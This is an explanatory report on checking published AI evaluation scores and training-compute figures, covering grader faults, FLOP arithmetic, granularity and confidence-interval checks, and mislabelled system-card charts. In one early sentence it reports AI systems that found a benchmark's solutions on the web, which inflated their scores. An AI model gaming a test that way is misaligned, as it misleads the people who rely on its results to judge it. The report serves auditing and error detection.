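# Verifying Reported Evaluation Results and Compute Accounting in AI Development

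## What is reported, and how a reported figure can be wrong

AI developers publish two kinds of figures about their models, test results and compute figures. A test result might be the share of a set of chemistry questions that a model answers correctly. A compute figure is the amount of computation used to train or run the model. Test results appear in an evaluation report, in which a developer or an outside tester describes how it tested a model and what the model scored. A system card is the developer's own report, published with the model. Compute figures are based on a compute record, which is a log, estimate or declaration of how much computation the developer's chips did, on which hardware and for what purpose.

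Readers usually have no second report to compare a published score with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a result. Of about 50,000 distinct scores, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and independent testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of these settings and the independent testers supplied about a sixth.

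### From the model's answers to the regulator's file

In an invented example, a model takes a test of 200 chemistry questions. A program called the evaluation harness gives the model the questions, records its answers and sends them for grading. The model answers 190 questions, and the other ten attempts crash before it can answer.

The answers themselves can give a false picture of the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that found a benchmark's solutions on the web, which raises the score, and systems that lacked a necessary tool or refused the task, which lowers it.

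The grader, which marks answers as right or wrong, may be a matching rule, a set of software tests or a second language model. It can be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a benchmark whose narrow tolerances led testers to underestimate one model by 17%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to validate automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

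A reported score can also be wrong because the grader did not run on every attempt. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined a public ranking of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) on an airline customer-service test. The software graded a conversation only if it ended in a particular way, and one general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. Only 51% of its attempts were graded, and the software recorded the rest as failures without showing an error message. When Liu graded all the attempts, the agent's accuracy on the tasks in question rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and its 13-point deficit against a specialised rival disappeared.

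The harness records questions, answers and verdicts in a log. A verdict can get lost before it reaches the log. *DUET* (2026) describes a case in which a grading model judged a run excellent and fully verified, but the software could not read the model's output and entered a middling default score. Logs can also include actions that the model never took. In 68% of the 2,334 airline records that Liu checked, the list of the agent's actions included steps that the grader had carried out to establish the right answer. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record still showed the whole correct sequence.

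Whoever then turns the log into a summary table must decide how to count the ten crashes. Counting them as failures gives a score of 120 out of 200, or 60.0%, while excluding them gives 120 out of 190, or 63.2%. Either rule is defensible, but the reader has to know which one the tester used. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. They also rescored the same saved outputs under different rules, which changed the scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

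When an employee copies the figure from the table into the text of the report, they can make simple mistakes, such as typing 66 instead of 60, reporting an earlier version's score as the released model's, or forgetting to mention that the model had web access.

The regulator's file is the last place a reported figure goes. Under the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and supplying it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A copy can become outdated even if it was accurate when it was made. After Liu reported the errors in the airline ranking, its maintainers confirmed them within five weeks and put notices on the web pages, but left the archived numbers unchanged. The notices do not reach anyone who had already copied a score into another document.

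### From chip logs to a total in FLOP

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which people sometimes confuse with total FLOP because the abbreviations look alike. The raw record is usually in chip-hours, also called GPU-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

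To get from hours to operations, a developer needs the chip's theoretical peak speed, which the manufacturer publishes, and the utilisation, the share of that peak which the work achieved:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

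*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) includes such a calculation for a model by the Italian company Engineering Group. The chips have a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

| Phase of training | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 2.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Adaptation to long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
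| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training (following instructions) | 4,000 | variable, below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

The reported GPU-hours may be wrong. The developer reports 12,000 GPU-hours for mid-training but states that it ran on 64 chips for 7 days, which comes to 10,752. A run of nearly eight days would account for the difference. The adaptation to long texts took about 20 hours on "up to" 512 chips. Using all 512 throughout would come to 10,240 GPU-hours, five times the reported 2,000, so either the run used far fewer chips most of the time or one of the numbers is wrong. The discrepancy hardly matters here because the larger figure would add about 2% to the total.

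Erben and colleagues note that a chip's peak speed is typically twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so using the data sheet's figure for the wrong format doubles or halves the result. Utilisation is hard to establish when two programs share a chip, because current tools cannot measure it for each program separately.

A reported compute figure also depends on what it counts. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures can be accurate, because the smaller one counts only the operations that the training needed. Hardware hours raise a similar problem, and disclosure guidance reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) asks developers to specify whether their hours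 cover training alone or also the testing that followed. Even a careful total is an approximation, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

### Four faults

Wrong figures come about in four ways, which differ in what the people responsible did and knew.

A clerical error is an unintended mistake in recording, copying, labelling or adding figures, such as the 66 typed for 60.

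An error of method occurs when someone correctly measures the wrong thing. The ranking that Liu examined listed a cost of $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99. The software correctly added up the cost of every logged call to a model, but the log contained each call twice, with one entry nested inside the other.

Selective reporting and fabrication are both misreporting, because both are intended to mislead. Selective reporting means choosing which true results to publish so that readers are misled. Fabrication means presenting a figure known to be false, whether invented or altered from a real one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference (running finished models for users) and 20% for training, while the whole facility works on one large training run.

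Two hypothetical cases show how a clerical error can become fabrication. In the first, the log shows 60%, an employee types 66%, and the company publishes it, which is a clerical error. In the second, the head of testing notices the mistake a week later, sees that it lifts the model above a competitor's, and leaves it. From then on, the company knowingly presents a score that no run produced, which is fabrication under the definition above. The word may seem harsh for a failure to act, and a court might well treat it more mildly than an invented number. Someone comparing the report with the log would find the same six-point gap in both cases, and could tell them apart only from dated messages or from how the company responds once somebody points out the gap.

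In the second case, a developer runs the 200 questions five times, scores 61.0, 62.5, 63.0, 64.5 and 68.0%, and reports 68.0%. The average is 63.8%. Chance alone can produce a gap like this. If runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five is on average about 3.5 points above the mean. A developer who knows this and reports "68.0%" without comment is reporting selectively. If the text says "best of five runs", the report isn't misleading, because the reader can discount the figure. If it says "result of a single run, the only one we made", the developer has fabricated the description, even though the score is real. A tester who sincerely takes the best run as a measure of typical performance has made an error of method.

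Testers can have good reasons to look for the best run, such as finding the most a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that testers with this aim will adjust their prompts between runs, and asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. In a test of dangerous knowledge, there is also a temptation to report the lowest score, because a low score makes the model look safer.

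### Consistency, correctness and completeness

A reader who has only the report cannot tell what the developer intended, so they need terms that describe the report itself. A report is consistent if its figures agree with one another, correct if they match what happened, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Suppose the developer ran the 200 questions once without web search (120 right, ten crashes) and once with it (150 right, no crashes). Four possible reports of these two runs show how a report can have some of these properties without the others.

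| What the developer prints | Consistent | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search: 120 of 200, 60% | yes | yes | no |
| Without search: 140 of 200, 70%, ten crashes. With search: 170 of 200, 85%, no crashes | yes | no | yes |
| Without search: 60% in the text, 63% in a table. With search: 75% | no | yes | no |
| Without search: 120 of 200, 66%, ten crashes. With search: 150 of 200, 75%, no crashes | no | no | yes |

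The report's figures of 60% and 63% are both correct, each under its own rule for crashes. They conflict because the developer printed both under one name and left out the rules. A report that is correct and complete would include the rules, so it would also be consistent. No other two of these properties guarantee the third.

A reader can check a report's consistency with only the report and a calculator, but checking its correctness takes the log or a new run. Completeness is harder to check, because the reader has to find out about things the report may not mention. Published standards help by listing what readers should expect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, includes a criterion on whether the tester validated an automatic grader, and against whom. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied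 that standard to the report on OpenAI's o3 model and found that, for one laboratory-protocol test, the report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part. A reader can use such a list to notice that a report does not describe its grader, but not to discover unpublished runs.

The same division appears in plans for checking compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates verifying a party's declared uses of AI chips from verifying that it has no undeclared ones.

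### Who relies on the figures

Kirgis and colleagues point out that test scores influence decisions about releasing, funding and deploying AI systems. A wrong score can lead a customer to buy the wrong product. Other developers use published scores to choose a design, and a team that trusted the airline ranking could have given up a general-purpose agent because of a fault in the grading software. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can verify that others are doing the same.

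Legal duties can depend on compute figures. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the AI Office within two weeks, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. No plausible error would put Engineering Group's model over this threshold. Its total is about 1/175 of the threshold, and would still be only 1/35 if every chip had run at its theoretical peak throughout.

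Closer to the threshold, a small error can decide whether a developer must notify. If 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, train a model for 60 days, they run for 5.76 million chip-hours. At 48% utilisation the total is 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer owes no notification on this ground, but at 49% it is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the duty applies. The guidance in *What Carries Forward?* is to give compute to one significant figure, which rounds both totals to 1 × 10²⁵.

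## Checking the arithmetic of evaluation results

The simplest consistency check needs only a table of counts and some addition.

### Adding up the rows

Suppose a developer gives a model 240 harmful prompts in four categories and reports how many of them the model refused.

| Category | Prompts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 60 | 57 | 95.00% |
| Cybercrime | 72 | 63 | 87.50% |
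| Fraud | 48 | 45 | 93.75% |
| Harassment | 60 | 54 | 90.00% |
| Total | 240 | 219 | 91.25% |

To check the table, the reader adds up each column of counts and compares the sum with the printed total. They then divide refusals by prompts in every row and compare the result with the printed rate. In this table, all the printed totals and rates match the calculated ones.

Suppose an employee types 36 refusals for cybercrime instead of 63. The rows then add up to 192, which is 27 short of the printed total. Because 27 is divisible by 9, the employee may have swapped two digits. A two-digit number with the digits a and b equals 10a + b, and swapping the digits makes it 10b + a. The difference is 9 × (a − b), so swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a gap divisible by 9. If a swap caused the gap of 27, the digits differ by 3. Of the four printed counts (57, 36, 45 and 54), only 36 has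 digits that differ by 3, and reversing them adds the missing 27.

A gap divisible by 9 is weak evidence on its own, because about one in nine arbitrary gaps is divisible by 9, and a dropped zero also produces such a gap (typing 5 for 50 leaves a gap of 45). Here the rate column is conclusive, because it still gives 87.5% for cybercrime, and 87.5% of 72 is 63.

This check works only if the mistake came after the software calculated the total. If the employee had swapped the digits earlier, the table would still add up, showing 36 refusals for cybercrime (50%) and a total of 192 (80%).

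Some published results contain enough counts for several such checks. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro performed on 48 problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. AI models had previously solved 13 of these problems between them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and 4 others, which makes 15, and the 4 new solutions raised the number solved by any model to 17. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. The model solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, which again makes 15. A mistake in any one of these counts would make at least one of the sums wrong.

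Rows can correctly add up to more than the total, however, when people can choose more than one category. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which 76 people worked with ordinary internet access and 77 could also use large language models (LLMs). In the internet group, the rows for sex add up to 76, but the rows for race and ethnicity add up to 80, even without the three people who preferred not to answer and the four whose answers are missing. A separate row shows that ten people selected more than one category. The 69 people who answered made 80 selections, which is 11 more than one each. These figures are consistent if nine of the ten chose two categories and one chose three. In the LLM group, there are six extra selections and six people who chose more than one category.

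### Averages of averages

The 91.25% headline score in the refusal table comes from pooling the counts, which gives every prompt the same weight. Averaging the four category rates would also be plausible, and gives 91.56% because every category then has the same weight. The pooled figure is slightly lower because cybercrime is the largest category and has the lowest refusal rate.

The gap can be much larger when the categories are less alike. If a model refuses 190 of 200 easy prompts and 20 of 40 hard ones, the pooled rate is 87.5% and the average of the two rates is 72.5%. Both are legitimate summaries, but a developer who calculates both and publishes the more flattering one without stating how it was calculated is reporting selectively.

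A reader who finds that a headline score does not match the rows should therefore calculate it under both averaging rules before suspecting a mistake. If the headline above the refusal table is 91.56%, the arithmetic is correct and the report only omits the averaging rule. Neither rule produces a headline of 93.1%, so in that case the reader has reason to ask the developer how it was calculated.

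### Which percentages are possible

Many reports give a percentage without the number of correct answers. A reader who knows the number of items can still test the percentage with a granularity check, because a model can only get a whole number of items right. A score on n items is possible only if 100k/n rounds to the printed figure for some whole number k.

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the check, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, for averages in psychology papers. Scrutiny's *GRIM*, the documentation of a software package for such checks, describes it as a test for both means and proportions. To check a percentage, the reader multiplies it by the number of items, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of items and compares the result with the reported percentage. Brown and Heathers give the example of a survey in which 29.1%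 of 847 participants agree with a statement, and leave the calculation to the reader. Since 29.1% of 847 is about 246.5, the count would have to be 246 or 247. These give 29.0% and 29.2%, so 29.1% is impossible.

The check can also expose an undisclosed exclusion. In the earlier chemistry test, leaving out the ten crashes gives a score of 63.2%. If the report gives this score alongside "200 questions", the reader can see that something is missing, because scores on 200 questions go up in steps of half a point. A score of 63.2% is possible with 190 questions, if 120 of the answers are correct. The check does not catch the mistyped 66%, because a model could have answered 132 of the 200 questions correctly.

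The check catches more wrong figures when a test has fewer items. There are 1,000 one-decimal percentages from 0.0% to 99.9%, and a test of n items can produce only about n of them. A random wrong figure therefore fails the check with a probability of about 1 − n/1000. If a report gives whole percentages, the check works only for tests with fewer than 100 items.

Averaging several runs weakens the check. If a model takes a test of 43 problems five times, the average score is a whole number divided by 5 × 43 = 215, so many more percentages are possible. Brown and Heathers make the same adjustment for questionnaires that average several questions.

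| Items | Runs averaged | Items × runs | Random wrong figures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 | 43 | 96% |
| 43 | 5 | 215 | 78% |
| 43 | 10 | 430 | 57% |
| 43 | 24 | 1,032 | none |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 80% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | none |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | none |

These probabilities apply to a single wrong figure, and the chance of catching at least one error is higher if a report contains several. With 750 items, a single random error goes undetected 75% of the time, but six independent errors all go undetected only about 18% of the time.

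The probabilities also hold only if errors are random and the grader marks each item either right or wrong. With partial credit, a score can fall between the steps even if no one made a mistake. A developer who invents a score can also pass the check easily by inventing the number of correct answers first and calculating the score from it.

### Two rates from a biology laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues suits the granularity check because its main result depends on a few people. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial mainly tested whether access to LLMs would help more of them complete the three core tasks. According to the abstract, 5.2% of the LLM group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

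Each percentage describes one group, so the correct denominator is the size of that group. With 77 people in the LLM group, 5.2% fits 4 successes, and with 76 in the internet group, 6.6% fits 5. The results section confirms both counts. The abstract gives only the total of 153 participants, and using that total would make 6.6% look impossible, because 10 people would be 6.5% and 11 would be 7.2%.

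The check is sensitive enough here to show which group had 76 people and which had 77. If the sizes were swapped, 4 of 76 would be 5.3% and 5 of 77 would be 6.5%, and neither would match the abstract. Recovering the counts also makes the result easier to interpret, because it shows that the difference of 1.4 percentage points between the groups is a difference of one person.

### A score of 97.6% on 43 problems

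In September 2026, OpenAI announced its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*, which reported a score of 97.6% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this tier has 43 problems. Solving 42 of them gives a score of 97.7%, and solving 41 gives 95.3%, so no whole number of solved problems rounds to 97.6%.

Truncation is one possible explanation, since 42/43 is 97.674%, which becomes 97.6% if the extra digits are cut off instead of rounded. But truncation does not produce the scores of the four other models in the same row of OpenAI's table.

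| Model | Printed score | Nearest result on 43 problems | Nearest result on 41 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 42 solved, 97.7% | 40 solved, 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 36 solved, 83.7% | 34 solved, 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 38 solved, 88.4% | 36 solved, 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 38 solved, 88.4% | 36 solved, 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 31 solved, 72.1% | 30 solved, 73.2% |

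Averaging is not a convincing explanation either, because the average of several runs on 43 problems could round to 97.6% only if there were at least 19 runs. OpenAI notes that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on a problem. That doesn't explain the figure, because the best of several single runs is still a whole number of problems out of 43.

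The most likely explanation is that 97.6% is a score out of 41 problems rather than 43. Epoch AI has published two of the 43, and unless it states otherwise, the scores on its own page cover only the 41 private problems. Four of the five scores in OpenAI's row match a whole number of problems out of 41. These are three distinct percentages, since 87.8% appears twice, and three arbitrary percentages would all match by chance less than once in 10,000 times. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of problems, so this is an inference, but a strong one, and there is no reason to call 97.6% an error.

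The remaining score, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to explain. It cannot come from a single run on a smaller subset of the problems, because no run on fewer than 47 problems can produce 83.0%. An average over repeated runs on the 41 problems could produce it only with at least 20 runs. Someone may have rounded 82.9% to 83%, and a spreadsheet may then have added the zero, but nothing in the announcement confirms this. The discrepancy is less than a tenth of a point and would not change any comparison in the row.

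Other FrontierMath figures show why readers need to establish the denominator before drawing conclusions. Epoch AI reports that its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and that the full benchmark now has 338. It lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, 147 in total. That is exactly 42% of the 350 problems in the benchmark before the removals. Dividing 147 by 338 instead gives 43%, which makes the reported figure look like a mistake.

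Two organisations can also test a model on different parts of the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests this as one reason its results for earlier models differed from OpenAI's, since one set had 180 problems and the other 290.

The number of problems that models have ever solved is yet another quantity. Later in September 2026, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem. This does not raise the 97.6% score to 100%. Similarly, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in its run, while the total solved by any model up to then was 17.

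### Recomputing a confidence interval

Evaluation reports often add a 95% confidence interval to a score. It is a range that allows for chance, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. For a simple percentage, the interval depends only on the share p, the number of items n and the choice of formula, so a reader can recalculate it. The textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

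For the refusal table, with p = 0.9125 and n = 240, this gives 91.3% ± 3.6 points. If the report has "± 1.8" instead, which is half the expected width, the developer has probably given the standard error, which leaves out the factor of 1.96. If the report has "± 1.1", the interval matches a sample of about 2,400 prompts. The tester may have run the 240 prompts ten times and treated the results as 2,400 independent prompts. Repeating a prompt shows how much the model's behaviour varies on it, but much less about how the model would respond to new prompts, so the interval is too narrow for generalising to new prompts.

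The textbook formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Many researchers use the Wilson formula instead, where z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The trial by Hong and colleagues also recorded how many participants reached an intermediate milestone in each task. The paper reports that 64.5% of the internet group reached it in the task of growing cells, with an interval from 53.3% to 74.3%. By the granularity check, 64.5% of 76 people is 49 people. For that count, the textbook formula gives 53.7% to 75.2%, while the Wilson formula gives exactly the printed interval. A reader who knew only the textbook formula might wrongly report an error.

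The same table does contain a labeling error. The LLM group's rate is 10.85 percentage points higher, but the interval for this difference appears as "−0.04, 0.25%", which does not contain that estimate. Recalculating the interval with the paper's stated method for differences gives −3.7% to 24.8%, or −0.04 to 0.25 as proportions, so only the percent sign is wrong. The intervals for the other three tasks in that part of the table have the same error, but the lower half, which covers only participants who attended regularly, gives its intervals in percent. The error does not affect the paper's conclusions.

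A reader can recalculate a p-value in a similar way. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the thing under test made no difference. Hong and colleagues report 0.759 for their main result. Nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four of them in the LLM group. If LLM access had no effect, those nine would be split between the two groups at random, and the chance of at least four being among the 77 people in the LLM group would be 0.759, which matches the reported value.

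### The record in psychology

Psychologists have used such checks on published papers for a decade, and have sometimes been able to compare the results with the raw data. Brown and Heathers searched three leading journals for recent articles containing the word "Likert", which refers to a type of questionnaire scale with whole-number answers. Of the 260 articles they examined, 71 had suitable data and samples small enough for the check. Of these, 36 contained at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size. Brown and Heathers rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16.

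They then requested the data behind the 21 articles with moderate or substantial problems. They received the data, or enough information to check the figures, for nine articles. All nine contained reporting errors, and two needed extensive corrections.

The most common cause of error was a wrong sample size. One article excluded several participants from the analysis but still counted them in the text. In others, some participants had not answered every question, so the average came from fewer people than the article stated. The same kind of error occurs when an evaluation reports a score on 200 questions but leaves out ten attempts that crashed. Other errors came from handling the numbers. One team selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the calculation for one group included another group's average as if it were a participant's answer. Some authors copied the wrong numbers from their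 statistics software, and one rounded 8.4448 first to 8.445 and then to 8.45.

Brown and Heathers reported no proven fabrication in the nine data sets they received. This is weak evidence that fabrication is rare, because they never received the other twelve, and an author who had invented data would have good reason not to send it. Five authors essentially refused to share their data.

When the data are unavailable, related figures sometimes help to distinguish a typing error from something worse. Brown and Heathers describe a comparison of two groups of 44 people with averages of 5.36 and 4.77. The t statistic, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them, is 2.31. If someone mistypes the first average as 5.63, the granularity check shows that it is impossible, but the t statistic in the article still fits the correct average, so a typing error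 is a natural explanation. If the article instead gives a t statistic of 3.36, this fits the impossible average, and someone may have calculated it from a made-up number. The impossible average could also have an innocent cause, such as a wrong sample size.

Statcheck, a program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, automates another of these checks. It searches a paper for results such as "t(86) = 2.31, p = .02", where 86 is the degrees of freedom, a number based on the sample size. It recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers and compares it with the printed one. R-bloggers' *Statcheck* explains that this is possible because the American Psychological Association's style guide prescribes a fixed format for such results. AI evaluation reports have no equivalent format, so a similar program would first have to work out which numbers belong together.

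Nuijten and her colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals, published between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers with these p-values had at least one that did not match its test statistic. In one paper in eight, a mismatch was large enough that it might have changed the conclusion about statistical significance.

The errors also tended to make results look significant, according to *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals* (Nuijten, 2016), which names publication bias as the most prominent possible cause. Journals prefer significant results, so an error that makes a result significant also makes it more likely to be published. Published errors can therefore favor significance even when no one intends to mislead. A company's reported scores could become skewed in the same way if its staff look for mistakes only when a score is disappointing.

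Both checks can raise false alarms. In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers found that they had misread the article and that some averages they had thought impossible came from a scale that combined several questions. Misuse has since become common enough to attract commentary. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discusses examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. It stresses that the GRIM test requires whole-number data and a known sample size.

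Statcheck can misjudge one-sided tests, which check for an effect in only one direction and usually halve the p-value. It searches the surrounding text for words such as "one-tailed", but according to R-bloggers it does not always recognise such a test. For t(86) = 1.80, the p-value is .08 in a two-sided test and .04 in a one-sided one. The usual threshold for significance is .05, so if statcheck misses the label, it flags a correct result as one of the serious errors.

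## Comparing text, tables, charts and logs

A cross-reference check compares two statements of the same quantity, such as a score that appears in both a report's abstract and one of its tables. It can catch errors that pass every arithmetic test. The mistyped 66% in the chemistry example passes a granularity check, but a reader who sees 60% in the table will notice the error.

A mismatch between two numbers is an error only if they describe the same thing, so the reader has to confirm that both come from the same model version, questions, settings and scoring rule. A match proves little if one number was copied from the other. If an employee types 66% into a table and software draws a chart from that table, the two will agree even if 66% is wrong. A developer who invents a score can also print it consistently throughout the report.

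### Text, tables and charts

Comparing the text with the tables, or one passage with another, mostly catches copying mistakes and figures left over from an older draft. In the paper on Evaluation Cards by Reuel and colleagues, the abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 and 12. A mismatch doesn't show which figure is right, so the reader needs further evidence. For the interviews, the paper's participant codes run from T1 to T7 and from P1 to P5, which makes 12. The two totals for results differ by about 0.1%, perhaps because the collection grew after someone wrote the abstract.

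Comparing a table with a chart can reveal a bar with the wrong height or label. Readers can check heights with a ruler. Suppose a chart has three bars labelled 60%, 75% and 80%, and the first two are 4 cm and 8 cm tall. Fifteen percentage points then take up 4 cm, so the axis must start at 45%, and the third bar should be 9.3 cm tall. If it is 7 cm tall, either its height or its label is wrong. Starting the axis at 45% is not an error, although it makes 75% look like twice 60%.

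A wrong label can reverse the meaning of a chart even if every bar is the right height. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate". A reader noticed that Mythos Preview had the highest score and suspected that the label was reversed.

The chart shows how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up theory. Anthropic first asked each model whether the theory existed, and then asked a question that assumed it did, such as how people usually apply it. Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it said the theory did not exist but then answered the second question as if it did. In the text below the chart, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview "the most consistent model" and the most likely to push back.

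Two pages later, two charts captioned "Hallucination rate" cover requests that the model cannot fulfil because it lacks a necessary tool or because the user has left out something, such as an attachment. Mythos Preview again has the highest scores, although Anthropic writes that it hallucinated least in both settings. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web digest of the system card, lists the values.

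| Test | Caption in the system card | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concepts | Dishonesty rate | 80.0% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Missing tools | Hallucination rate | 84.8% | 26.0% | 61.8% |

The hallucination caption is almost certainly reversed. In explaining the second test, Anthropic warns that the charts show an elevated hallucination rate for Opus 4.6 because it selected prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. If the caption is right, Opus 4.6 hallucinated on only 26.0% of the missing-tool prompts, the lowest rate of the three models, which does not fit the warning. If the bars show the share of prompts without a hallucination, Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 74.0% and Mythos Preview on 15.2%, which fits. Anthropic also describes transcripts in which earlier models often made up a tool's output, while Mythos Preview consistently said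 it lacked the tool. The dishonesty caption is probably reversed too, but the only evidence is Anthropic's remark about consistency and pushing back.

Anthropic left both captions unchanged when it revised the document on April 8, 2026, the day after publication. The changelog lists four corrections, none of them to these charts. A page on a personal wiki, *claude mythos preview*, mentions further corrections on April 14 but does not list them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the captions then.

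Meanwhile, the digest had presented the same bars as rates of honesty and non-hallucination, without mentioning the conflict. Someone who copies the first figure from the digest will report that Mythos Preview was honest 80% of the time, whereas the system card gives 80% as its rate of dishonesty.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on charts in three sections two days after publication. It also corrected its description of another chart's results.

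### Earlier reports and raw logs

Comparing a developer's new report with an earlier one can reveal changed scores and altered or dropped tests. If an old model's score is 63% in one report and 58% in the next, the model is presumably the same, but the test may have changed, a new run may have scored lower by chance, or one of the figures may be wrong. A test missing from the new report is worth asking about, because the developer may have left out an unwelcome result.

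Results often differ between reports because the method has changed. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used a harder version of its test with made-up concepts because the previous version no longer distinguished between models, and it warned readers not to compare the results directly with earlier ones. It also changed a test of factual knowledge in 12 languages, which had asked each question only in its original language, by adding translations into the other 11. Without these notes, a reader could wrongly conclude from a lower score on a harder test that the model was worse.

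Comparing a report with the raw log catches mistakes that predate the first table. These mistakes carry through to the text, tables and charts alike, so comparing the three with one another doesn't reveal them. With the log, the reader can count the correct answers, recalculate the score and check that the settings match the report's description.

In one of its April 8 corrections, Anthropic fixed an error of this kind by removing a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. A reader of the system card could hardly have noticed the error without the original conversation. In another correction, Anthropic changed its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

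Logs can be wrong too. Liu found that the airline records included actions the agent had never taken. A developer could also edit a log before handing it over, unless it had already published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.

### Different figures for the same benchmark

Comparing a developer's figure with one that an outside tester measured independently can reveal errors in the developer's settings, grading and record-keeping, and even an invented score. But the two figures often differ even when neither is wrong.

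SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks. OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them from o3-mini onwards, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 from Claude 4 onwards. Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, which is 80.1%. On the full set, it would score 76.4% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 81.0% if it solved them all. A gap of up to 3.7 points could therefore come from the choice of tasks alone. The granularity check can show that a score of 80.1% did not come from a single run on all 500 tasks, because such a run could produce 80.0% or 80.2% but nothing in between.

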